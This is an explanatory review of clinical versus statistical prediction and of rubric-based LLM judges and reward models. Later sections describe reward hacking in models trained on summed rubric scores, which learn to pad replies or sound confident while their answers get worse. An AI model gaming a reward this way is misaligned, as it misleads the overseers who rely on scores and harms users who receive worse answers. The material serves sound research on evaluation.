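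Grove and Meehl reject some experts' claim that they can outperform a formula by understanding the individual case. They argue that this would require a well-supported theory, access to the facts the theory needs, and accurate measurements of those facts, none of which the social sciences can supply. They also argue that complicated relationships strengthen the case for calculation over intuition. If a supermarket set its prices by a strange formula involving logarithms, for example, customers would have even more reason to want the cashier to use a calculator.

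### Models of the judge and equal weights

In 1970, Lewis Goldberg showed that a formula can be more accurate than an expert even when it is based only on that expert's judgments. He used the ratings of 29 clinicians who had tried to tell psychosis from neurosis from patients' scores on a personality test. For each clinician, he fitted an equation that predicted the clinician's ratings from the test scores, without using the patients' diagnoses. When he then checked the equations against the diagnoses, every equation was more accurate than the clinician it imitated. Grove and Meehl report that the improvement is small but that 15 studies have replicated it.

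The equation captures the weights that the clinician uses on average and leaves out the variation from case to case. It also leaves out any good reason the clinician had for treating a case differently. Psychologists separate the two with the *lens model*, in which the accuracy of a judge is

r = G·R(e)·R(s) + C·√(1 − R(e)²)·√(1 − R(s)²).

R(e) is how well the best formula predicts the outcome, and R(s) is how closely the judge's verdicts follow a formula fitted to them. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. C measures whether the judge's departures from the formula fitted to their verdicts contain information about the outcome.

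Suppose R(e) is 0.70, R(s) is 0.80 and G is 0.95. If the judge's departures from the model are pure noise, C is zero and the judge's accuracy is 0.53. The model of the judge has an accuracy of 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.67. To beat the model, the judge would need a C above about 0.31. Kuncel and colleagues report that C is typically zero or very small.

The judge's weights may not be worth copying either. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan found in 1974 that formulas with random weights did as well as models of the judge, as long as each weight had the right sign. Equal weights are a natural choice when there is too little data to estimate better ones. In another of Goldberg's experiments, judges received feedback on their accuracy over 861 trials and still did much worse than an equally weighted sum of four variables. With enough data, fitted weights can improve on equal ones. In the studies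 that Grove and Meehl reviewed, weighted formulas did best.

Experts still have the important job of deciding which variables belong in the formula and whether each one counts for or against.

### Averaging ratings and forecasts

An interviewer who rates several answers can average the ratings or form an overall impression from them. Conway and colleagues found that having several ratings made interviewers agree more when a mechanical rule combined the ratings, but they found no evidence that it helped when interviewers combined them subjectively. This makes sense because errors in separate ratings cancel only if all the ratings count, and an interviewer who bases the overall score on one memorable answer loses most of that benefit. The comparison concerns agreement, so it does not show that the mechanically combined ratings predicted job performance better. The finding suggests that many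 employers miss part of the benefit of structure, since few of them combine ratings statistically even in structured interviews.

The same approach works in fields where nobody can build a good formula from past cases. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) points out that Meehl's comparisons need a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. Forecasters of wars and political crises often lack such data. Mellers and colleagues note that the Syrian civil war happened only once, and that the earlier wars an analyst might compare it with were few and very different from one another.

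A formula can still combine people's forecasts of such events. Mellers and some of her co-authors belonged to the Good Judgment Project, which won all four years of a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence community. The project recruited volunteers, trained some of them, put some into teams and combined their probabilities with an algorithm. More than half of the improvement from training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together came from reducing noise. This surprised the researchers, who had expected training to work mainly by reducing bias.

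A plain average of forecasts can waste information if people know different things. Suppose three analysts start at even odds on a ceasefire, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises the probability to 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they raise the odds to about 12.7 to 1, or 93%. The average of the three forecasts is still 70%. If all three had read the same report, 70% would be correct. The Good Judgment Project therefore pushed its averages toward 0% or 100%, and did this most when forecasters had worked independently. It made no adjustment for its best forecasters, who worked in teams and had already shared what they knew.

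The right rule for combining judgments depends on why they differ. Averaging is suitable when three graders score the same flaw differently, but if each grader has found a different real flaw in a program, averaging their overall scores would understate how bad the program is.

### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. A sociologist's equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The equation has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare, but the cast is enough to predict that the professor won't go. Each fact of this kind is rare, but there may be so many of them that a sizable share of cases has one.

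Grove and Meehl accept the example but doubt that it justifies most of the exceptions experts make. If an expert and a formula give the same prediction, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the cases on which they disagree. If experts were usually right in those cases, they would beat the formula overall, but in the studies they seldom do.

This argument shows that experts are usually no better than the formula when they disagree with it, but they could still be right about cases like the broken leg. Most disagreements may come from inconsistent weighting, and a few from well-founded exceptions. Grove and Meehl recognize this and warn that telling experts to stop making exceptions could reduce their accuracy, if they gave up the good exceptions but kept the inconsistent weights. In 1996, they knew of no study that had tested this.

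The arithmetic is simplest for someone who sees a formula's yes-or-no prediction and can reverse it. Each override either corrects an error or creates one. If an expert overrides n predictions, and the formula was wrong in a share q of them, the number of correct predictions changes by

n·q − n·(1 − q) = n·(2q − 1).

Suppose a formula is right in 700 of 1,000 cases and an expert overrides 100 of its predictions. The overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are correct.

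| Formula's errors among the 100 overridden cases | Errors corrected | Errors created | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (cases chosen at random) | 30 | 70 | 660 |
| 45 | 45 | 55 | 690 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 700 |
| 60 | 60 | 40 | 720 |

The second row shows that overriding the formula can make predictions worse even when the expert has good reason to doubt it. The expert has found cases where the formula is wrong 1.5 times as often as usual, which takes some skill, but the formula is still right in most of them. Overriding it improves predictions only in cases where it is wrong more than half the time.

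The threshold is one half only if both kinds of error are equally harmful. If missing a serious flaw is more harmful than a false alarm, a lower chance of error justifies overruling a "safe" verdict, just as it justifies showing a critic's warning. But a well-designed formula would already reflect this difference, so a grader who adjusts for it again may be counting the same risk twice.

A broken leg passes the test because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows how a broken leg affects a person's plans. The unsafe file name in the upload function also passes, because a grader can demonstrate the flaw by testing the function. By contrast, an interviewer who rejects a high-scoring applicant for seeming evasive may be wrong both about the evasiveness and about whether it affects the applicant's work.

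### When conditions change

People also defend discretion by arguing that a formula reflects the past, while an expert can respond when the world changes. Kuncel and colleagues reply that they know of no evidence of such a change in hiring, where the main dimensions of job performance have been stable for decades. They add that a weighted sum keeps most of its accuracy when the ideal weights change, unless a variable that used to count in someone's favor starts to count against them. If that did happen, they argue, experts could put new weights into the formula, which would still apply them more consistently than the experts could.

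Grove and Meehl add that changed conditions can mislead experts too, since their intuitions come from past cases. They still recommend checking a formula periodically and updating it after a major change, such as a new law on probation. These replies are convincing for tasks that stay stable, but would be less convincing if the people or systems being judged learned the formula and changed their behavior to suit it, because a variable could then quickly lose its predictive value.

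### Overrides in hiring, bail and parole

Economists have since studied what happens when people can overrule a formula at work. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. According to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, managers learned whether each applicant scored in the highest, middle or lowest group, but still made the hiring decisions. Workers stayed about 15% longer on average after a firm began testing.

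The researchers counted a hire as an exception when a manager chose someone from a lower-scoring group while a higher-scoring applicant was available. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions because they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. The result is evidence that the typical exception led to a worse hire, though some exceptions may have been good. Length of employment is also only one measure of a good hire, and a manager might accept a shorter stay in exchange for other qualities.

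Judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and an algorithm recommends release or detention based on the risk that the defendant will miss a hearing or commit a new crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large American city who often overruled these recommendations. It is hard to tell whether the judges were right, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But defendants are assigned to judges almost at random, so the outcomes under lenient judges help to estimate what defendants detained by stricter judges would have done.

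The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who released more people would otherwise look less accurate just for being lenient. In this comparison, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

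The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They were similar to the rest in experience, politics and demographics, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overruled the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for similar-looking defendants, but they seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have.

Angelova and colleagues tested this much as Goldberg had with clinicians, by training a new algorithm to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts about each defendant. The less skilled judges did worse than this model of them, so their departures from it were mostly noise, as in Goldberg's study. The skilled judges did better than their model, so their departures contained real information. In the lens model's terms, they seem to have had the rare positive C that justifies discretion.

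The less skilled judges gave too much weight to weak evidence, such as an out-of-state address. They also became stricter after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, detaining more low-risk defendants with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. In a survey, the less skilled judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the skilled judges gave more to mental health, drug use and financial resources. The survey covers only what judges say they consider, but it suggests that other judges could be taught to use some of the useful private information, or that it could be added to the algorithm.

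A court could not have picked out the skilled judges by their experience or confidence. It would need a record of each judge's overrides and what happened afterwards, with enough cases to tell skill from luck. The average result therefore supports limiting overrides by default, but banning them would also prevent the ones that help.

Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied parole supervision in Georgia for people released from prison between 2013 and 2015. An algorithm gave each person a risk score from 1 to 10 and recommended a level of supervision, which the parole officer could change. Among 8,352 people with scores near a boundary between levels, officers changed the level in about a quarter of cases.

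| Officer's decision | People | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 6,157 | 62% |
| Chose stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Chose lighter supervision | 941 | 63% |

Assamidanov and Powell use the assignment of people to different officers to estimate the effect of these changes. They conclude that stricter supervision reduced new arrests and that lighter supervision made no significant difference. This does not show that officers predicted risk better than the algorithm, because stricter supervision might have helped anyone near the boundary, including people chosen at random. The raw arrest rates are also ambiguous, because the officers might have recognized dangerous people and prevented their crimes, or might have been strict with people who were less likely to be arrested anyway. To measure the officers' judgment, researchers would have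 to compare the people they chose for stricter supervision with similar people who received it by lottery.

### Using the expert's judgment as an input

An organization can also let experts influence the result without giving them the final word by making their ratings one of the formula's inputs. Fitting the formula to past cases increases the weight on the ratings if they add useful information and shrinks it toward zero if they are mostly noise.

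Results so far are mixed on whether adding human judgment to a statistical model improves its predictions. Mellers and colleagues describe a model that combined people's forecasts with data on past clinical trials to predict which vaccines and treatments would succeed, and it was more accurate than the statistical model alone. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, therapists and a model predicted which patients would stop injuring themselves. The model was right for 67% of patients and the therapists for 63%, not a significant difference. Adding the therapists' predictions to the model did not measurably improve its accuracy, which was then 65%, and therapists who were more confident were no more accurate.

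This approach does not solve the broken-leg problem, because past cases provide too little data to weight a fact that has hardly ever occurred. A rule can deal with some of these facts in advance. The form for the upload function could ask whether the grader found any other way for users to damage each other's files, and require a working demonstration. The rule would then reject any program for which the grader provided one. The grader would still search freely, but could overrule the other answers only with evidence that someone else can check.

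## Rubrics for LLM judges

An LLM judge can fill in a form, and a formula then computes the verdict from its answers. The form is usually a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. Suppose a parent tells a chatbot "My baby has a fever", and someone has written this rubric for grading the reply.

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months needs urgent medical care | 5 | no |
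| Warns against giving aspirin | 3 | yes |
| Explains how to take the temperature | 2 | yes |
| Recommends frequent feeds | 2 | yes |
| Lists signs of dehydration | 2 | yes |
| Recommends a cold bath | −4 | no |

In each call, the judge sees the question, the reply and one criterion, and answers yes or no. A program then adds up the weights of the criteria that the reply meets and divides the total by the sum of the positive weights. This reply scores 9/14, or 0.64. If it had also recommended a cold bath, it would have scored 5/14, or 0.36. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source tool that works this way.

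The rubric fixes the questions, their weights and how the answers are combined. The judge still has to find the relevant sentence and decide whether a vague remark about seeing a doctor is enough. Writing the rubric leaves the most to judgment, and developers often leave that step to another LLM. Whoever writes the rubric can easily make a bad choice. For example, under this rubric, a reply that contained only the advice about urgent care would score 0.36, well below the reply that left that advice out.

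### Agreement on single criteria

Asking an LLM judge for each score in a separate call reduces the halo effect, in which the judge's general impression of a piece of work influences every score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that separate calls roughly halved the effect.

Verdicts on single criteria can also be very repeatable. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers about software five times each. It gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 criteria, and the average kappa between runs was 0.98. Haldar and Hockenmaier found much less consistency when they reran judges on overall verdicts, but those judges were weaker models doing other tasks, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference.

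Judges from different companies agree less. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports from three AI research assistants on 931 criteria written by experts. The judges agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 28% of the criteria about critical analysis, roughly twice the rate for criteria about listing items or giving detail. Both ranked the assistants in the same order, but Gemini gave OpenAI's assistant a score of 0.77 and Sonnet gave it 0.62, so it could meet a fixed pass mark under Gemini and miss the same mark under Sonnet.

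Physicians disagree about single criteria too. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) has 5,000 health conversations and rubrics written by physicians. For 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, several physicians judged whether each reply met them. OpenAI measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies the met and the unmet criteria. Random guessing scores at most about 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample and got 0.707. In *MeditronFO* (2026), Google's open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698 against the physicians, who scored 0.672 against one another.

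A model can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other without knowing more medicine than they do. For example, if each physician independently departs from their shared view on 15% of yes-or-no verdicts, two physicians agree 74.5% of the time, while a model that always gives the shared view agrees with each of them 85% of the time.

### The same judge with and without a rubric

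Agreement on individual criteria doesn't ensure a better overall verdict. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested this by having the same three Claude models judge the same work in several ways. They invented 12 cloud-computing accounts with known security problems and prepared 72 reports on them, 24 correct and 48 with a single flaw, such as a missed or invented finding. When the judges used a checklist, a report had to pass every check.

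| Way of judging | Correct reports passed (strictest to most lenient judge) |
|---|---|
| Overall verdict, no criteria | 100% for all three |
| General 1–5 scale, top score needed to pass | 12.5% to 79.2% |
| Six checks written by a person | 95.8% to 100% |
| Twelve checks written by Claude Opus | 0% to 4.2% |

The overall verdict was too lenient, although it looks best in the table. The judges passed between 75% and 100% of the reports that missed a finding, because they had no instruction to check for completeness. Claude Sonnet caught every flaw with the six human-written checks. It also did so with the twelve generated checks, but only because those checks failed almost every report. Most of the wrongly failed reports lacked something the task had never required, such as advice on fixing the problem.

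The judges agreed far more on specific checks than on the general scale. All three came from one company, so they probably agreed more than a mixed panel would. Rerunning a checklist changed at most 3.2% of the answers. The checks also worked without separate yes-or-no answers. When Sonnet read all six as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 97.9% of the correct reports, compared with 95.8% for the checklist.

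Rubrics helped much less on two public collections of texts that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. On RAGTruth, Sonnet passed 80.6% of the faithful texts and caught 88.1% of the unfaithful ones when it gave a single overall verdict. With ten general checks written by Opus, it passed only 41.2% and caught 95.0%, so the average of the two rates fell from 84% to 68%. With three checks, the average was 85%, about the same as with the overall verdict. On SummEdits, a collection of summaries, the average fell from 84% without a rubric to 80% with ten checks.

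Requiring a text to pass every check caused part of the problem. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good texts, independently of one another, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of good texts pass all ten, even though each check would look reasonable on its own.

### Missing, overlapping and misdirected criteria

A rubric cannot give credit for a quality that its author forgot. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for an analysis of the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ. An LLM wrote a rubric that gave points for listing all the companies and describing each one, and an answer with a few lines each on Apple, Amazon and other firms scored well. A better answer would have explained that a complete analysis is impractical, then chosen some firms and a method. The rubric had no criterion for this, and it rewarded answers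 for attempting the complete analysis.

Overlapping criteria count the same quality several times. If the fever rubric had separate criteria for the type of thermometer, where to put it and when to repeat the reading, a reply could earn six points for taking the temperature, which is a minor topic.

LLM judges can agree more closely with one another even when their rubric is faulty. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric without using human labels made LLM judges agree more with one another, but not with people.

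### Decomposing and filtering criteria

*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Meta, describes an automatic procedure meant to repair all three faults. The procedure writes a new rubric for each question.

1. An LLM reads the question and eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes criteria.
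2. If more than two samples meet a criterion, the LLM splits it into narrower ones, because a criterion that most answers meet does little to separate them.
3. One filter removes any criterion that favors an answer from Llama 3 8B, a weak model, over one from GPT-4o. Another removes criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
4. Splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. The average rubric grows from about 7 criteria to about 20.
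5. A formula sets the weights so that overlapping criteria count for less.

The last step comes from an upper limit on the probability that the weighted sum prefers the worse of two answers:

exp(−½ · (w·μ)² / (wᵀΣw)).

Here w is the list of weights, μ is how strongly each criterion favors the better answer, and Σ holds the variances and covariances of the criteria's errors. The limit is smaller when the criteria are useful and larger when they overlap. Estimating μ requires labeled answers, so the method estimates only the overlap and sets the weights to Σ^(−1/2) multiplied by a list of ones. For example, if three criteria each have a variance of 1, and the first two correlate at 0.8 but are unrelated to the third, the first two get a weight of 0.75 each and the third gets 1.

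The researchers tested the rubrics on 350 difficult pairs of answers from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They also tested them on about 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers from a collection called PPE. The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer.

| | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
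|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Rubric written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Rubric written with sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Full method, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Full method, weights chosen by an LLM | 72.4% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
| Full method, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

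The full method raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench by 17.7 points, but 11.2 of those points came from showing sample answers to the rubric's author, before any splitting or filtering. In the other three columns, ordinary rubrics made the judges worse even when written with sample answers, and only the full method did better than no rubric. Rubrics written from the question alone may have scored low partly because of ties, since broad criteria often give two answers the same total. With only 350 pairs, the differences between the weighting methods on JudgeBench are too small to be certain, but the methods ranked in the same order in all four columns.

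The gain also depended on which model produced the samples. The method reached only 62.3% on JudgeBench when all the samples came from GPT-4o, compared with 72.4% when they all came from Gemini. Shen and colleagues think that seeing different styles of reasoning leads to better criteria. Gemini, the stronger model, may also have solved problems that GPT-4o could not, and its correct answers may have been included in the rubric. Some of the benefit would then come from a second answer, much as it did when people read critiques of exam answers.

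The team trained models on 4,000 real user prompts, using the rubrics as rewards. The reward rose by up to 160% for Qwen3-4B and 60% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 10–20% for earlier rubric methods. These percentages are poor evidence of quality because each method's models were trained on its own reward. The outside tests are more informative. On HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, Qwen3-4B gained 16.0 points in following instructions, 12.5 in completeness and 5.5 in accuracy. But HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so its results might not reveal a weakness common to rubrics.

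### Fixed, case-specific and comparison-based rubrics

A developer can use one rubric for every question or write a new one for each. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with both kinds and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench questions. The model scored 29.0% when trained with four general criteria, such as being correct and concise, and 37.2% when trained with criteria written for each question. Keeping only the criteria marked as essential gave 35.6%, so the less important ones helped a little. Giving the rubric writer a reference answer also helped. In a related test, rubrics that o3-mini wrote with a reference answer led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.4% for rubrics it wrote without one.

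Criteria written by people show the same pattern. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) found that LLM judges recognized good health answers best when they used criteria that physicians had written for the specific question. Criteria shared by many questions were less useful, partly because good and bad answers often both met them and so received the same score. The test was probably easy, because the bad answers came from a model that had been told to satisfy rubrics for unrelated questions. When LLMs wrote criteria without being given examples, the results were a poor match for the physicians' criteria.

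Fu and colleagues try to close gaps in rubrics by having one LLM write criteria in five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, accuracy on JudgeBench was 74.8%, against 67.8% for the best of three methods without roles. As a training reward, the combined rubric beat the best method without roles by 1.7 points on BiGGen Bench, a general test, and by 3.4 on HealthBench-Hard. Fu and colleagues remove only exact duplicates, because they think a concern that several roles share is probably important. Shen and colleagues instead reduce the weight of shared concerns. Both methods improved accuracy, so it is unclear how much harm overlap does in practice.

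A rubric can also include the mistakes that a particular model tends to make. In *ACTREVIEW*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write useful criticisms of scientific papers. For each training case, GPT-5.4 read two good criticisms and several of the model's own attempts, then wrote a rubric that covered what to aim for and what the attempts had got wrong. An attempt that violated any of the rubric's absolute requirements got a reward of zero. Human evaluators found the trained model's advice more useful for revising a paper, but it still had weaknesses in technical accuracy.

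*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the judge write the criteria after seeing the two answers it must compare. The judge lists the differences between them, turns these into weighted criteria and scores each criterion from −2 to 2, depending on which answer is better and by how much. A program then calculates the weighted average. Qualities that the answers share are left out, which should prevent many ties. The system outperformed earlier reward models on four benchmarks and improved training results when it replaced a reward model.

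This lets the judge choose the questions but fixes the last step. The judge still gets a written guide to the kinds of criteria it should prefer, which the researchers refined using about 2,000 human preferences. Comparing every pair takes a lot of compute in training, where eight attempts at a question make 28 pairs, so the system picks one attempt at random and compares the other seven with it.

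### Adding up verdicts or weighing the whole rubric

Gunjal and colleagues found that an LLM judge's own weighing of criteria worked better than a sum of its verdicts, although formulas have usually matched or beaten people at combining evidence. In one version of their reward, GPT-4o-mini judged each criterion separately and a formula added up the weights. In the other, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and rated the answer from 1 to 10. The table shows how models trained with each version scored on HealthBench questions and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

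| Reward used in training | HealthBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 24.9% | 34.1% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.6% | 37.8% |
| Verdicts added up, rubric by o3-mini | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Verdicts added up, rubric by GPT-4o | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Whole rubric weighed by the judge, rubric by o3-mini | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| Whole rubric weighed by the judge, rubric by GPT-4o | 31.9% | 36.6% |

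Models trained with a judge that weighed the rubric's criteria itself outscored models trained on a sum of per-criterion scores by 5.5 and 2.2 points on HealthBench and by 5.3 and 6.3 points on GPQA. The GPQA gaps are uncertain because scores had standard deviations of 2 to 5 points between repeated evaluations. The HealthBench result is more surprising, because that benchmark adds up points for separate criteria, which should favor models trained on a sum. Training with a judge that had a reference answer but no rubric worked almost as well as training with the best rubric.

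Poor weights don't seem to explain Gunjal and colleagues' result. They simply gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) changed the weights in a similar experiment and the sum did no better. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a criterion's weight can also misrepresent its influence when a judge gives graded scores instead of yes or no. If meeting one criterion raises its score from 0.1 to 0.9 and meeting another raises it from 0.4 to 0.6, the first has four times the influence at the same weight. The sums in Gunjal's experiment used yes-or-no verdicts, so this cannot explain their result.

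A more likely reason is that the model trains on the score. An applicant to dental school can't test thousands of applications against the dean's equation and keep what works, but a model in training does something close to that. When the score is a sum, a reply earns points for a reminder about feeds however badly it handles the urgent decision, and the model can learn to include the reminder much more easily than it can learn to handle the decision well.

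*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this by training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and varying how the judge's verdicts became a reward. Coverage in the table is the model's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is its score on the shared criteria, such as whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly. Physicians wrote these shared criteria, and they were not used in training.

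| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Verdicts added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Verdicts added up, with other weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Verdicts added up, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Whole rubric weighed by the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Criteria in groups, all of which must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

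Training on the sum improved coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see what the sum would reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had reported a similar reversal and attributed it to failures that the rubrics did not mention. The two explanations are compatible, since no criterion penalized burying the important advice.

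A judge that weighed the whole rubric recovered 10.7 of the 28.1 points lost. A formula that grouped related criteria recovered nearly as much. It counted the criteria in a group only if the answer met all of them, so easy points could not make up for a missing essential in the same group. This suggests that the main problem is adding up separate criteria, rather than using a formula. The result also fits the human record better than Gunjal's comparison does, because the formulas that beat experts usually scored people who had not been trained on those formulas. In science, however, weighing the whole rubric and grouping the original criteria each recovered at most 3.2 points, while rewritten groups with failure clauses recovered 7.5.

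Both studies also changed more than the combining step. A judge that rates the answer against the whole rubric doesn't give a separate verdict on each criterion, and it can mark the answer down for rambling even if no criterion mentions it. To isolate the combining step, researchers would have to give the judge a list of finished verdicts and compare its overall rating with the score a formula computes from the same list. The answers would have to come from a model trained on neither the judge's ratings nor the formula's scores.

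### Leaving a question open

Rubric designers can give the judge some freedom without letting it decide everything by impression. Rao and Callison-Burch let the judge answer "cannot assess" and require a short explanation for each verdict, so a reader can see what the judge relied on. The failure clauses in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* can veto a whole group of criteria, for example if the reply delays urgent care, whatever else it contains. Removing the clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, but repeated training runs differed by about as much.

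An open question can have a much larger effect. The six human-written checks for Asgari's security reports caught none of 12 reports that omitted a real problem the author had not planned for. The researchers then showed 36 reports labeled pass or fail to Claude Opus and had it revise its own rubric. Opus added a check on whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the account. With that check, Sonnet caught all 12 omissions, including eight in accounts that Opus had not seen labels for. The revised rubric still failed 6 of 36 correct reports, but older checks caused all six failures.

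The question worked so well partly because the judge had a complete inventory of each account to compare with the report. A judge reviewing the file-upload function has no such inventory and would have to find the unsafe file name itself.

Models also tended to remove the open question when the researchers asked them to improve the rubric without labels. In two attempts, Opus deleted it from nearly every rubric, once calling it "vague", and the number of omissions caught fell from 12 to 3 in one attempt and to 1 in the other. Sonnet replaced the question with a list of the problems it expected, which caught 3 omissions. Haiku kept the question but wrote the expected answer into several versions, and its rubrics caught 8. When the researchers barred the models from deleting or rewriting checks that came from human labels, the rubrics still caught every omission in the eight accounts used for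 testing.

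## Training models on scores and on written feedback

When developers train a model on a judge's scores, the model, called the policy, shifts toward whatever raises those scores. An error in the judge can therefore misjudge the policy's current answers and also change the ones it writes later. In training, noise and bias in the scores have very different effects.

### Choosing the best of several answers

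The simplest way to use scores is to have the policy write several answers and keep the one that scores highest. If the quality of the answers is normally distributed and the judge is perfect, the best of eight is on average 1.42 standard deviations better than a typical answer. A noisy judge sometimes picks a worse one. If its errors are also normally distributed and unrelated to quality, the average gain is

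gain = √r(xx) × (gain with a perfect judge),

because √r(xx) is the correlation between the scores and true quality. With a reliability of 0.49, the gain from eight candidates falls to 0.7 × 1.42, or about 1.0.

| Candidates | Perfect judge | Reliability 0.49 | Reliability 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.45 | 1.03 |

This kind of noise weakens selection but does not make the chosen answers worse than average. A developer can compensate for it by scoring more answers or by scoring each answer several times. With a reliability of 0.49, scoring 32 answers once each gives a gain of 1.45, about the same as a perfect judge gives with eight. Scoring eight answers four times each takes the same number of judge calls but gives 1.27, so scoring more answers is better if the policy can generate them with little compute.

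The winning answer's score exaggerates the gain. At a reliability of 0.49, the top-scoring of eight answers scores about 2.0 standard deviations of true quality above average but is only about 1.0 better. The rest is luck and disappears when somebody scores the answer again.

### Errors that a policy can learn

Several of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard training method, to train their policies or as a baseline. The policy writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer gets a score. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. With both steps, scores of 3, 5, 5 and 7 become −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. GRPO then makes the answers with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

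If one judge scores the whole group, its level noise has no effect, because marking every answer a point lower leaves the results unchanged. Occasion noise slows training but favors no particular kind of answer, so it mostly averages out over thousands of scores. Pattern noise is more dangerous. If two judges rank answers differently because one gives extra credit for confident language, a developer who uses many such judges can treat the difference as noise, but training on that one judge puts a constant bias in the reward, and the policy can learn to sound confident.

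A single round of selection may not reveal that a score rewards confidence as well as quality. Suppose the score equals true quality plus half a point for each unit of confidence, and quality and confidence are unrelated and vary equally. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight answers still raises quality by 1.27 standard deviations, while confidence rises by 0.64. But training repeats the selection, and confidence may eventually become much easier to increase than quality. If the policy then gains four units of confidence by leaving out warnings that were worth one unit of quality, its score rises by one point while its answers get worse. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

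### Similar judges with very different results

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers may therefore be a poor predictor of what happens when a policy trains on that judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this by treating the scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which they called the gold-standard judge, as correct. It scored answers to general user requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and they used about 164,000 of its scores to train smaller judges built on Qwen3 models.

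Some of these judges learned to give a score immediately. The others learned to reason first, by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and scores. A round of reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the gold judge's, though this mainly taught them to finish their reasoning and give a valid score.

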